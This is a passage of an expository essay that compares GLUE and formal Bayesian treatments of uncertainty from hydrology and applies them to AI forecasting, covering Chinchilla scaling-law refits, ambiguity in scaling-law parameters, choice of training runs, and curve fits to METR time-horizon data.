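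After Beven and others objected, Clark, Kavetski and Fenicia (2012) described their alternative in *Reply to comment by K. Beven et al.* A Bayesian modeller writes down assumptions about the errors, fits the model, checks the assumptions against the actual errors and independent data, and revises them. Clark et al. could find no such procedure for a GLUE score, and questioned whether Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency makes fewer assumptions than the simplest normal error model. It makes no fewer when ranking fits, because both depend only on the sum of squared errors and so put every fit in the same order. They differ only in how quickly the weights fall as that sum grows.

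Clark's routine is good advice, but it needs many observations. A modeller with five years of daily river flows can detect a correlation between successive errors as small as about 0.05, whereas in the 13 losses that OpenAI published, the correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.54 to be distinguishable from chance. With so few points, a forecaster could assume independent errors, find no problem when checking, and still be badly mistaken.

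### The reply: lack of knowledge is not noise

The defenders of GLUE distinguish aleatory error from epistemic error. Aleatory error behaves like random noise with stable properties, so it averages out over a long record. Epistemic error comes from lack of knowledge and may change character without warning. Beven and Smith (2014), in *Concepts of Information Content and Likelihood in Parameter Calibration for Hydrological Simulation Models*, give the example of storms after which more water apparently left a catchment than had fallen on it as rain. The rain gauges must have missed some of the rain, or the flow readings were wrong. Data from more storms won't necessarily cancel such errors, and the next error may be of a different kind.

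They argue that a formal likelihood treats both kinds of error as noise and therefore overstates how much the data reveal. For independent normal errors, the ratio of the likelihoods of two fits is approximately

(error variance of the worse fit / error variance of the better fit)^(N/2)

where N is the number of observations. If the variances differ by 5%, the likelihood favours the better fit by about 11 to 1 with 100 observations and by about 4 × 10¹⁰ to 1 with 1,000. Both fits look almost the same on a graph in either case. A forecaster who weights by likelihood would split the weight unevenly in the first case, and in the second would in effect discard one fit.

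If the errors are independent noise, this is correct, because a small advantage that persists over 1,000 independent trials is strong evidence. Beven and Smith object that river data don't provide 1,000 independent trials. They argue that when a model does well on two very similar storms, the second success should count for less than success on a different kind of storm.

This stretching is much weaker for short AI records. With 13 observations, a 5% difference in variance gives odds of only 1.4 to 1, and reaching 11 to 1 would take a difference of about 46%. Stretching becomes serious when a forecaster uses dense data, for example by fitting a curve to thousands of loss readings logged during a single training run. Neighbouring readings are closely related, so the log contains far fewer independent pieces of evidence than readings.

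Clark and colleagues reply that modellers should use a better error model, which can include correlation and other patterns. If each error has a correlation of 0.8 with the one before it, then by a common rule of thumb 1,000 observations carry about as much information as 111 independent ones. The odds for a 5% difference then fall from 4 × 10¹⁰ to about 15 to 1. Accounting for correlation therefore removes most of the overconfidence without giving up probability. But the correlation has to be stable to be estimated, and Beven and Smith say that with epistemic errors it generally isn't.

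### Choosing how steeply the weights fall

The two sides' weights turn out to be members of one family. In GLUE, a common weight for a fit is

weight = (error variance)^(−T)

where T is a number the forecaster chooses. If T is 0, every accepted fit counts equally. A very large T gives almost all the weight to the best fit. Setting T to N/2 gives the formal likelihood for independent normal errors with unknown variance. The usual choice in GLUE is 1, which would be the formal likelihood for a record of just two observations.

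Choosing T therefore amounts to estimating how many independent observations the record is worth, which people can debate using evidence. Someone with 40 training runs from four closely related sets of experiments might set T at 20 if they believe the runs' errors are independent, or near 2 if they think each set shares one large error. Reporting the band for both values would show readers how much it depends on that judgement.

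Beven and Smith suggest giving more weight to accurate measurements and unusual events, and less to repetitive or inconsistent data. They want modellers to judge the observations before running any model. Otherwise a modeller can dismiss every observation the model fails to fit as misleading. For AI, several sizes of one model released on the same day would count as partial repetition, and the first system trained by a new method would be an unusual and informative event. A benchmark result is suspect if the answers were in the training data, but the forecaster should look for evidence of that before seeing whether the result lies on the forecast curve.

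### Attempts at reconciliation

Beven, Smith and Freer (2008), in *So just why would a modeller choose to be incoherent?*, answered Mantovan and Todini by presenting formal Bayesian analysis as a special case of GLUE for modellers willing to make very strong assumptions about the errors. GLUE can be coherent when it uses a formal likelihood. Clark and colleagues call the "special case" claim a misrepresentation, partly because almost all GLUE studies compute predictions from the accepted parameter sets alone. A Bayesian prediction also includes the residual error that the likelihood assumes.

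In *Equifinality of formal (DREAM) and informal (GLUE) Bayesian approaches in hydrologic modeling?* (2008), Vrugt, ter Braak and colleagues tested both approaches on two American rivers, the Leaf and the French Broad. They fitted a five-parameter model to five years of daily data and evaluated it on later years. For GLUE, they drew 100,000 parameter sets, kept the best 1% and set T to 1. For the Bayesian analysis, they used DREAM, a sampler that concentrates its draws where the probability is high. This analysis also allowed for correlated errors and gave each of nearly 60 storms its own correction to the measured rainfall.

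| River and period | Observations inside the 95% range, DREAM | Observations inside the 95% range, GLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf, fitting | 94.2% | 76.9% |
| Leaf, evaluation | 92.2% | 72.1% |
| French Broad, fitting | 94.8% | 88.4% |
| French Broad, evaluation | 93.2% | 88.8% |

Vrugt and colleagues conclude that GLUE and DREAM can give very similar estimates of total uncertainty. The widths of the ranges support this, since GLUE's were only about 10% wider on average, but the coverage does not. On the Leaf River, more than a quarter of later observations fell outside GLUE's 95% range, which should have missed only 5%. That range was slightly wider than DREAM's, but it was too wide on some days and too narrow on others.

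The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the likelihood, because in it only the Bayesian analysis could correct the rainfall data, although a GLUE analysis could have included rainfall errors too. GLUE also needed only about a twentieth of the computation, but that matters little for AI trends.

A third reconciliation treats GLUE as a form of approximate Bayesian computation (ABC). In ABC, an analyst draws a parameter set, uses it to simulate a data set with random errors, and keeps the parameter set if the simulated data are close enough to the real data. This avoids writing down a likelihood. David Nott and colleagues set out the connection with GLUE in 2012, and Mojtaba Sadegh and Jasper Vrugt developed it in 2013.

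GLUE usually leaves out the simulated random errors. Suppose a forecaster accepts any curve that passes within a fixed distance of every observation and gives all accepted curves equal weight. This produces the same result as Bayes' rule when errors are equally probable anywhere within that distance and impossible beyond it. The forecaster has therefore adopted an error model without writing it down, and can check that model against the misses. If most misses are tiny and a few are close to the limit, for example, equal probability describes them poorly.

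### Limits of acceptability

In 2005 Beven proposed replacing the single score with limits of acceptability, ranges set around each observation before running the model. A parameter set is behavioural only if

lower limit < prediction < upper limit, for every observation

Beven bases the limits on what he calls effective observation error. This includes error in the measuring instrument and any difference between the quantity the instrument measures and the quantity the model predicts. A river model may predict average soil moisture over a grid square several metres across, while a field worker measures it in a small sample from one spot. Even a perfect model's prediction would differ from that measurement. The limits don't need to be symmetrical around the observation or equally wide everywhere.

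The inputs also contain errors, so Beven would test each parameter set together with a possible version of the inputs. A parameter set that fails with the published rainfall record might pass with a plausibly corrected one. Forecasting AI capability from training compute would require the same approach, because outsiders often have only estimates of the compute.

Fits that pass can still receive different weights. The simplest scheme is a triangle, with the weight highest at the observed value and falling to zero at each limit. A trapezium gives full weight across a central range where the forecaster can't tell which value is right. A normal curve would have to be cut off at the limits, because it otherwise gives even a very poor fit a small positive weight.

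The forecaster then has to combine the weights for all the observations into one, which can reintroduce stretching. If a curve passes halfway between the observed value and the limit for each of 14 AI systems, its triangular weight is 0.5 every time. Averaging these weights gives 0.5, but multiplying them gives about 1 in 16,000.

Limits of acceptability partly answer the criticism that GLUE is incoherent. Each new observation adds a test that can remove curves but not restore them, so the full range of the band never widens. An exact repeat of an old observation with the same limits changes nothing, which is what Beven and Smith want from redundant data.

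Clark and colleagues read the rectangles, triangles and trapeziums as error models that assume uniform, triangular and trapezoidal distributions, and they welcomed them as a step towards Bayesian practice. But they remained unconvinced, because the scheme still treats the error at each time as independent of the one before, and they knew of no tests on artificial data with a known right answer. They made a similar point about *Ensemble evaluation of hydrological model hypotheses* (Krueger, Freer and colleagues, 2010), which used GLUE to evaluate 72 variants of a soil moisture model while accounting for errors in parameters, structure and data together. They thought its useful part was comparing many model structures, which any statistical framework allows.

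Requiring a curve to pass every test also risks rejecting the true curve. If a forecaster uses published 95% intervals as the limits and the errors are independent, the true curve passes all 14 tests only 49% of the time. To raise that to 95%, the limits must extend about 2.9 standard deviations each way instead of 2, assuming normal errors.

### When every model fails

Strict limits sometimes reject everything. Beven cites a 1996 study in which every parameter set of a detailed catchment model failed 10 of its 13 limits. Beven treats such a failure as useful, as does the reanalysis of the Gwy data, although it may be hard to tell whether the model, its inputs or the observations are at fault.

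In 1991, Gerrit van Straten and Karel Keesman were modelling algae in Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, and no version of their simplest model passed. They widened their limits by 50%, "to accommodate the apparent structural error", and some versions then passed.

Widening the limits turns them from a judgement about the data into one that also includes an allowance for the model's failings, set at whatever size was needed to get a result. It can also change the forecast substantially. In the example of five time horizons, limits of ±0.3 doublings around each observation give the quadratic a band from 11.5 to 20.6 doublings four years ahead. Limits half as wide again give 9.0 to 24.0, a band about 65% wider. A forecaster who widens the limits should publish the original failure and both bands. Using the wider band also means assuming that the model will be no more wrong in the future than it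 was in the past.

Clark and colleagues would rather find the faulty part of a model than reject or rescue the whole model. This is practical for a scaling law. If no version of the five-parameter formula passes, researchers can test the term for model size by comparing training runs that use the same amount of text but different model sizes. They can then test the term for the amount of text in the same way. If only one term fails, they know which one to replace.

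Beven (2026), in *Deep Learning, Epistemic Uncertainties and the Inexact Sciences*, still defends equifinality. Beven's first priority is to look for epistemic errors in the data before any modelling, which Beven says is still not standard practice, and the second is to judge models by whether they are fit for purpose. Beven also remains sceptical of formal attempts to separate the sources of error. In one Bayesian study, the estimated corrections to storm rainfall ranged from 0.5 to more than 3 times the measured amount, which Beven considers physically unrealistic. Vrugt's corrections were mostly close to 1, so results seem to vary from case to case.

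Beven accepts that a model may predict well for unknown reasons, and that this is good enough for some routine forecasting, but not for predicting what happens when conditions change. A forecast of AI capabilities several years ahead usually covers larger models, new training methods and different hardware, so close agreement with past data is weaker evidence than it would be for a forecast of next week's river flow. A forecast's purpose also affects how strict the threshold should be, since a missed danger may do more harm than a false alarm.

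### Could AI data support such limits?

Training loss is the most promising case. Researchers can train the same model several times, changing only the random seed that sets its initial weights and the order of its training text, and see how much the final loss varies. With only five repeats, if the losses are normally distributed, the 95% interval for their true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Repeats are affordable mainly for small models, so the forecaster has to guess whether the largest ones vary by the same amount.

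Random seeds account for only part of the error. A scaling law normally describes well-tuned training runs, and poor settings, such as a badly chosen step size, raise the loss above what the model could have reached. The true curve is then more likely to lie below a measured loss than above it, so the limits should probably extend further down than up, which a symmetrical error model would not allow for. If researchers set limits from seed variation alone, they may well reject every scaling law, because a simple formula is unlikely to match the losses that precisely across a wide range of model sizes.

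Benchmark scores have several kinds of error, of which only sampling error is easy to calculate. If a system solves 80% of 200 independent problems, the 95% sampling error on its score is about ±5.5 percentage points. Using four times as many problems would halve this, but would not correct wrong answer keys or leaked answers. Leaked answers raise the score, while poor prompting or too little computing time lowers it, so evaluators can adjust the upper and lower limits of acceptability separately. They can investigate each source of error, for example by re-marking a sample of problems or trying better prompts. The limits would still depend on judgement, but other people could challenge each part of it.

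For time horizons, METR's published intervals could serve as a starting point for the limits, although they are wide. Limits of ±1 doubling, about as wide as METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, would give the straight line in the five-point example a band from about 200 to 13,000 hours. The quadratic's band would run from less than a minute to more than 200 million hours, which is useless as a forecast. A longer record would narrow both bands, but limits this wide can't rule out much curvature on their own.

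Separate limits may also exaggerate the uncertainty in the trend. They allow the earliest measurement to be too high and the latest too low, so a much steeper curve can pass. But all the systems attempt the same tasks, so an error in the human times affects every time horizon, as well as adding noise to each. If all the human times were 30% too long, every time horizon would be too long by the same factor, and the doubling time would not change. As Beven suggests for rainfall, a forecaster could test each curve together with a possible correction to the human times and use narrower limits for the remaining errors. The possible corrections would have to cover errors that grow with task length, because those would still change the slope.

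## How many scaling laws fit the same training runs

Very different values of E, A, α, B and β can match the same training losses almost equally well. Some of these differences hardly affect a forecast, while others change the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of a hundred or more. This is true even though scaling laws ought to be the easiest case for a forecaster, since training losses are far more precise than time horizons and researchers choose which models to train.

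### The usual fitting procedure

Most researchers who fit the five-parameter formula follow the 2022 paper by Hoffmann's team. They compare the natural logarithms of the predicted and measured losses, so a difference of 0.01 is a miss of about 1%. They score each miss with the Huber loss, which here treats any miss above 0.1% as large, and average the scores to get the fitting error.

A computer then looks for the parameters with the smallest error. It starts from a guess, changes the parameters in whatever direction reduces the error, and stops when no small change reduces it further. This search can stop short of the best fit, so Hoffmann's team ran it from each point on a grid of 4,500 guesses and kept the best result.

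Mlodozeniec and Frei see two problems with this procedure. It doesn't show how far its answer is from the best possible fit, and it returns one set of parameters even if very different sets fit nearly as well. A better search solves only the first problem.

### The Chinchilla refits

The 2022 paper itself gave conflicting estimates of how much text a model of a given size should be trained on. Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models and used the results to design a larger one, Chinchilla. Two of their three estimation methods gave a token ratio (D/N, the number of training tokens per model weight) of about 20. The third, fitting the five-parameter formula, implied about 70 for a model like Chinchilla.

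In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 245 of the training runs from the positions and colours of points in a published figure. They dropped five outliers, which had very little text for their size, and refitted the formula to the other 240. The refit implied a ratio of about 20, in line with the other two methods. A member of the original team then explained that the team's optimiser had stopped too early because they had averaged the errors instead of adding them up. The same fault had made the original confidence intervals so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

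The table compares the original fit with two refits, one without the five outliers and one with them. The predicted losses are calculated from each fit's published parameters, for models trained on 20 tokens per model parameter.

| | Original fit | Refit, 240 runs | Refit, 245 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 | 1.89 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 12,530 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.452 |
| Loss at 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations | 2.53 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
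| Loss at 3 × 10²¹ operations | 2.20 | 2.22 | 2.23 |
| Loss at 10²⁶ operations | 1.80 | 1.88 | 1.94 |

B varies thirtyfold across the three fits, but their predicted losses agree closely for models of the size Hoffmann's team trained. The fits differ mainly in how they divide the loss between the floor, E, and the part that more text can remove. A higher floor with a faster decline predicts much the same loss as a lower floor with a slower decline until the models become much larger.

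At 10²⁶ operations, the original fit and the first refit predict losses only about 4% apart. But the curve is nearly flat there, so reaching a loss of 1.88 takes about 46 times as much compute under the first refit as under the original fit. Under the second refit, the loss never falls to 1.88, because its floor is 1.89. A forecaster should therefore state whether a band describes the loss at a given level of compute or the compute needed for a given loss.

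The original error came mostly from poor optimisation. On the 240 runs, a likelihood-ratio test rejects the original parameters in favour of the refit, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁶. The difference between the two refits comes instead from five of the 245 runs. Including them raises the standard error of B from about 1,300 to about 62,000, so the data barely constrain B on its own.

### A search that guarantees its limits

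Mlodozeniec and Frei used branch and bound to try to distinguish poor optimisation from real ambiguity. This method divides the parameter space into boxes and rules out whole boxes at a time.

The method needs a cheap way to find the best error that any curve in a box could achieve. For a law with one input, such as compute, they rewrite the formula as

L = E + C·rˢ

Here C is the loss above the floor at the smallest training run, r is e^(−α), and s is the logarithm of the ratio of a run's size to the smallest run's size. Raising E, C or r never lowers the predicted loss for any run in the data, so the lowest prediction in a box comes from the corner where all three are smallest, and the highest comes from the corner where all three are largest.

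Suppose a box contains values of E from 1.6 to 1.8, C from 1.0 to 1.2 and α from 0.2 to 0.3. For a run 100 times larger than the smallest, every curve in the box predicts a loss between 1.85 and 2.28. If the measured loss was 2.5, every curve misses it by at least 9%. Scoring these minimum misses in the usual way and averaging them over all the runs gives a lower bound on the error of any curve in the box. If this bound is too high, the computer discards the box. Otherwise, it cuts the box in half and repeats the test on each half.

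To find the upper edge of a forecast, the computer always works on the remaining box with the highest possible prediction. It stops when every curve in that box fits within the tolerance plus a small allowance that the researcher sets. No near-optimal fit in the declared parameter ranges can then predict a value higher than that box's maximum. To find the lower edge, the computer follows the same procedure but always works on the box with the lowest possible prediction.

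The guarantee applies only to the search. The formula could still be wrong, the tolerance could be unreasonable, and the truth could lie outside the band.

### A case built to be ambiguous

Mlodozeniec and Frei first demonstrated the method on artificial data. They made a curve from two power laws, with loss falling at an exponent of about 0.47 up to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations and about 0.33 after that. They took ten points between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ operations, added random errors of 2%, and fitted a three-parameter formula with a floor and a single power law.

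Two of the fits had errors less than 0.12% apart, and the better one was provably within 0.02% of the minimum error, so a better optimiser could not have shown which to use. At 300 times the largest training compute, the two fits differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. The guaranteed band for all fits within 1% of the minimum error ran from a loss of 0.120 to 0.239.

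They chose this curve to make several fits do well, so the example shows that severe ambiguity can occur, but not how often. The losses are also unrealistic for language models, falling from about 9.4 to 0.3 over the training range.

The formula for the artificial curve gives a true loss of about 0.045 at 3 × 10²³ operations, far below the guaranteed band. The band contains every near-optimal curve of the fitted shape, so all of them overestimate the loss at this scale. The fitted formula has only one exponent, so it can match the slowdown only by raising its floor, which makes it level off too early.

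A forecaster could have seen this from the quality of the fit. The minimum error that Mlodozeniec and Frei report corresponds to an average miss of about 6%, whereas random errors of 2% produce an average miss of about 1.6%. If the forecaster had set limits of acceptability of ±5.6% around each point, the true curve would have stayed within them at all ten points about 95% of the time. Every curve of the three-parameter form would have failed, because a curve that misses by 6% on average must miss at least one point by at least that much.

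The near-optimal set therefore lacks a threshold based on measurement error and more than one shape of curve, both safeguards that GLUE could have provided. It also lacks weights, but this matters much less because fits with errors within 1% of the minimum would get almost equal weights anyway.

### Four real sets of training runs

The evidence from real models is less clear. Mlodozeniec and Frei used four sets of training runs: 149 from Apple, 133 that Meta trained for Llama 3, 123 from the Chinchilla paper and 81 from an open project called Delphi. They fitted the five-parameter formula to each set with the standard procedure, using 3,125 starting points. They then searched for parameters that fitted at least as well but predicted the highest or lowest loss at 300 times the largest training compute. The compute needed to reach the same loss differed between these two extremes by a factor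 of 14 in one set and up to 146 in the others.

These figures reflect poor optimisation as well as the ambiguity of the data. The standard fits had errors between 2% and 180% above the minimum. At 180%, the band includes every curve with an error up to 2.8 times the minimum. A stricter tolerance would make the band narrower.

On the other hand, the full band for the same tolerance can only be wider than the one Mlodozeniec and Frei found, because they looked for the extremes by local search from 20 starting points. The guaranteed search needed too much computation for five parameters. Nobody yet knows how wide the bands would be if they contained only fits within, say, 1% of the best.

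More starting points usually reduced the error and narrowed the band. For Llama 3, however, a grid of 32 starting points found a better fit than the grid of 3,125.

The differences also look larger as ratios of compute than as gaps in loss. On the first Chinchilla refit, at 300 times the compute of the largest of the 123 runs, a 14-fold change in compute corresponds to a change in loss of about 0.09, or 4%, and a 146-fold change to about 0.21, or 11%. The uncertainty is smaller for a developer predicting loss from a known budget than for someone predicting when a model will cross a fixed loss. If training compute grew fourfold a year, a 14-fold increase would take nearly two years and a 146-fold increase about three and a half.

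All four bands assume that the five-parameter formula has the right shape. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a more flexible formula:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

The extra exponent, γ, lets the benefit of a larger model depend on how much text it is trained on. On Farseer, a large public collection of runs, the standard formula had an R² of 0.995 and the flexible one 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit. The standard formula's error was about three times the flexible one's when they were extrapolated to larger models, but the two did about equally well on the most distant predictions. On an L-shaped selection of the runs, the standard formula's error in those distant predictions was six times the flexible one's. A tiny difference in fit can therefore accompany a large difference in the forecast, and how much the choice of formula matters depends on which runs the researchers use. A GLUE band for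 loss should include both formulas.

### Why A and B can be impossible to separate

One cause of ambiguous parameters is well understood. Many developers train all their models at the same token ratio, often about 20, because it makes good use of compute. If every run has D = kN, model size and text always increase together. When α and β are equal, the formula becomes

L = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α

Only the sum in brackets affects the loss, so the runs do not determine A and B separately. Suppose both exponents are 0.35 and the ratio is 20. A fit with A = 400 and B = 400 gives a sum of about 540, and so does a fit with A = 190 and B = 1,000. The two fits make nearly identical predictions at that ratio for models of any size. At a ratio of 1,000, their predictions differ. For a model with a billion weights, the first predicts a loss 0.31 above the floor and the second predicts 0.20 above it.

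In practice the exponents are close but not equal. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) proved that, for runs at a single token ratio, the condition number grows in proportion to 1/(α − β)². The square root of the condition number is how many times more uncertain the worst-determined combination of A and B is than the best-determined one. Halving the gap between the exponents makes the condition number four times as large.

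For the original Chinchilla exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, and 14 model sizes, the condition number is between 1,000 and 10,000, so the worst-determined combination is roughly 30 to 100 times as uncertain as the best-determined one. The exponents in the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues are only 0.018 apart, which would make the condition number about ten times higher. More runs at the same ratio reduce the overall uncertainty but do not remove this imbalance.

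### Testing more varied training runs

Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 small models, with 5 to 77 million weights, on five collections of text. They compared two ways of choosing the runs. The narrow design used 12 token ratios between 1 and 5. The varied design combined ten model sizes with 12 amounts of text, so that the two changed independently. They fitted four scaling laws to each design and predicted the losses of models they had held back.

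The varied design predicted better than the narrow design in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons, and its typical error was 0.156, compared with 0.237. The narrow design had fitted its own training runs better, with an R² of 0.985 against 0.953, so choosing between the two by their fit to past data would have favoured the one that predicted worse.

The 1,500 comparisons are not independent. They repeat 50 combinations of text, scaling law and training stage with 30 random starts of the optimiser, and all use the same trained models. The varied design had the lower average error in 49 of the 50 combinations, which is still strong evidence for models of this size. Its advantage was smaller when the held-back models lay just beyond the narrow design's range of ratios. It had the lower error in 72.1% of those comparisons, against 98.7% for the other held-back models.

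Other tests gave weaker results. When Kricheli and colleagues matched the number of runs exactly and tried every subset of the 12 ratios, varied designs did better in 68.5% of comparisons for the five-parameter formula. On training runs published by other groups, which included much larger models, varied designs did better in about half of comparisons. The mathematics of using a single ratio doesn't depend on model size, but the practical benefit of varying the ratio remains unproven for large models.

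They also checked 24 published sets of training runs against a target condition number of 100, and 13 failed. Three of these used a single ratio and would fail at any target. Nine of the other ten had estimated condition numbers between 120 and 380. The target is a choice, much like an acceptability threshold. A failure means that the runs determine A and B weakly, but the forecast may still be useful.

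Varying the token ratio across runs doesn't guarantee a stable fit. The Chinchilla runs have token ratios from 0.04 to 341, yet refitting them moved β from 0.285 to 0.366. The four sets of runs that Mlodozeniec and Frei studied also contain several ratios each, so a shared ratio can't be the main reason for their wide bands.

### Ambiguous parameters and ambiguous forecasts

How much an ambiguous parameter matters depends on the prediction. If every past run had a token ratio of 20 and the next model will too, the split between A and B has almost no effect on its predicted loss. The forecaster can replace both terms with one and fit a three-parameter formula. But if the developer plans to train a small model on far more text, the split strongly affects the prediction.

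The choice of fit also affects decisions about how to spend compute. In one pair of fits by Kricheli and colleagues on Wikipedia text, the best model size for a thousand times more compute was about 12 times larger under the fit to the narrow design and about 110 times larger under the fit to the varied design. The second fit may not be right, since its floor had fallen to zero, the lowest value allowed.

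Some conclusions hold despite considerable uncertainty in the parameters. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the model sizes in the Chinchilla paper did not match the descriptions of the models. Three ways of counting the weights gave sizes up to 15.2% apart, but all three led to similar scaling-law parameters and a best ratio of about 20 training tokens per model parameter.

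They then deliberately altered the model sizes. Multiplying every size by a constant mostly affected A rather than α. Adding a constant to every size distorted the fit more, because it changes small models proportionally more than large ones. As the added constant went from about −40 million weights to +40 million, α rose from 0.20 to 0.48 and the best ratio no longer stayed the same across budgets. Researchers can make this kind of error by counting or omitting the weights that represent individual tokens. A GLUE analysis could allow for it by testing each curve with both counts.

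Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can still rely on the Chinchilla advice. Their experiments show how far the best fit moves when the inputs change, not how many other fits are nearly as good. Besiroglu and colleagues found that for training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, the data were consistent with a best ratio of 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

That wide range may matter less than it seems. Under their central refit, choosing a ratio of 4 instead of 20 at 10²⁶ operations raises the predicted loss by only 0.002. Offsetting this would take about 18% more compute. That would be expensive for a run of this size, but it is far smaller than the 46-fold disagreement between the original fit and the refit over the compute needed to reach a loss of 1.88.

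The floor, E, affects long-range forecasts most directly, because the other terms shrink as models grow. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) describes it as the hardest parameter to determine, since this requires runs in which everything else is large, and those cost the most. The artificial example with ten points had only one input, so there were no separate A and B to confuse, but the forecasts still disagreed because the floor and the exponent could compensate for each other. Varying the token ratio alone can't resolve that kind of ambiguity.

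### Choosing better training runs

Researchers can reduce some of this ambiguity before they train anything. Kricheli and colleagues recommend using at least two widely separated token ratios, with the same model sizes at each. Ten runs at a ratio of 20 and ten at 400 would meet their target. The condition number depends only on the planned runs and a rough guess at the exponents, so researchers can calculate it in advance. Kricheli and colleagues haven't yet tested this design in an experiment.

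A model trained at 400 tokens per weight needs 20 times the compute of an equally large model trained at 20, so the second half of the plan would use about 95% of the compute budget. A developer with a fixed budget would have to use smaller models throughout and extrapolate further to reach a large one. A third ratio between these two does little to separate A and B, but it can show that the formula has the wrong shape, which may well be more useful for a long-range forecast.

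Using a wider range of model sizes reduces the trade-off between the floor and the exponents. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) finds that formulas with several power-law terms are very poorly determined when the pilot runs cover a narrow range of sizes. It suggests either widening the range or using a simpler three-parameter formula. The simpler formula produces a narrower band, but that band can exclude the truth, as the artificial example showed.

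The accepted curves can also help a forecaster choose the next training run. Mlodozeniec and Frei point to a 2026 method by Li and colleagues that chooses runs by how much they should reduce the forecast's uncertainty relative to their cost. A GLUE forecaster can do something similar by looking for runs that need little compute and on which the accepted curves disagree. The three Chinchilla fits in the table differ by only about 0.03 in predicted loss for a model trained with 3 × 10²¹ operations at 20 tokens per weight. For a model with 300 million weights and 300 billion tokens, they predict losses of 2.46, 2.49 and 2.52, which is about twice the spread for less than a fifth of the compute. That run's ratio of 1,000 tokens per weight lies well outside the Chinchilla data, though, so a surprising result could also mean that the formula fails there.

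## How many curves fit the record of AI capabilities

Forecasts of AI capability are uncertain at three levels. Each system's time horizon is an estimate with its own error. A trend through those estimates has uncertain parameters, such as its doubling time, even if its shape is right. The shape may also be wrong, which usually matters most for forecasts several years ahead. Researchers can choose training runs that make a scaling law less ambiguous, but capability forecasters have to use whatever systems companies release.

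### Four shapes fitted to the same results

METR works in two steps, estimating a time horizon for each system and then fitting a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, did both at once with item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who answered questions of different difficulty. In this model, the probability that a system completes a task is

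P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − d)))

Here θ is the system's ability, d is the task's difficulty, and k is how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. A system succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability.

Moss assumed that a task's difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes people. Moss then added a random amount for each task, because tasks that take people equally long are not equally hard for AI. This random variation was large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as a typical task 4.7 times longer.

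Each system's ability is the value of a trend at its release date, plus a random amount. Moss tried four trends. The linear trend has two parameters and makes the time horizon grow exponentially, because difficulty depends on the logarithm of time. The quadratic has three parameters and bends upwards. The power law also has three and can bend either way. The saturating trend has four and levels off at a ceiling.

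Moss made the forecasts in February 2026, with data up to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025.

| Shape | One-month horizon: mean date and 95% interval | 125-year horizon: mean date and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
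| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

A model by AI Futures, a forecasting group, uses a 125-year horizon as a possible threshold for AI that can automate coding. The mean dates from the linear and quadratic shapes differ by 10 months for the one-month horizon and by 31 months for the 125-year horizon. A forecaster who included only the linear shape would publish a 28-month interval for the longer horizon. Including all three growing shapes gives a range of 63 months, and adding the saturating shape removes the upper limit.

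The units matter when comparing these dates with later measurements, because METR counts a month of work as 167 hours, while a calendar month has about 730. If the time horizon started at METR's 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and doubled every 4.3 months, Moss's estimate for the linear shape, it would reach 167 hours around September 2027 and 730 hours around June 2028. Moss's linear date is closer to June 2028, so the forecasts seem to use calendar months.

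### Do the four shapes fit equally well?

Moss compared the shapes by ELPD-LOO. This score is calculated by leaving out each observation in turn, fitting the model to the rest, and summing the logarithms of the probabilities that the fitted models give to the omitted observations. The four scores differed by at most about 6 points. Read as a likelihood ratio, 6 points is e⁶, or about 400 to 1, so the likelihood-ratio cut of one seventh would discard the worst shape.

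Whether a gap of 6 points is large depends on the standard error of the difference between the two scores. This can be much smaller than the standard error of either score, because a surprising result lowers all four scores together. Fifteen systems and 228 tasks make about 3,400 pairs, so a gap of 6 points averages less than 0.002 per pair. If the difference between two shapes typically varied by 0.1 from pair to pair, the standard error of the total difference would be about 5.8, and the gap could easily be due to chance. If it varied by only 0.02, the standard error would be about 1.2, and the gap would be strong evidence that one shape fits better. Moss's claim that the shapes fit equally well therefore depends on the standard errors, not on the size of the gap alone.

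This score may also be unreliable for comparing trends. Moss's model gives each system its own random deviation from the trend. If the score leaves out one system's result on one task at a time, as is usual, the system's results on the other tasks still determine its ability quite precisely. The trend then has little effect on the prediction, so even a trend with a badly wrong shape could score well. A better test would leave out every result from the latest systems and predict those results from the trend alone.

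Other parts of the analysis support Moss's conclusion more directly. Moss also tried a curve that reaches an infinite time horizon on a particular date, and the data barely changed the range of dates assumed at the start. The power law's fitted exponent did count against growth slower than exponential, but this doesn't exclude a future ceiling, because the early part of a saturating curve can look straight.

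Moss did not test how much the forecasts depend on the priors. With so little information about the curve's shape, the priors could affect the intervals as strongly as parameter ranges affect a GLUE band.

### Adding the older systems

METR's Thomas Kwa objected that the record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of the shapes probably wouldn't fit the earlier trend well. Kwa guessed that the linear shape and a power law that bends slightly upwards would fit the whole period best.

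Moss refitted all four shapes to every available system. The scores then differed by at most about 3 points, a likelihood ratio of about 20 to 1, so the longer record separated the shapes less than the short one had. The systems before Claude 3.5 Sonnet introduce a kink that a single smooth trend fits poorly, and Moss thinks it is probably better to leave them out.

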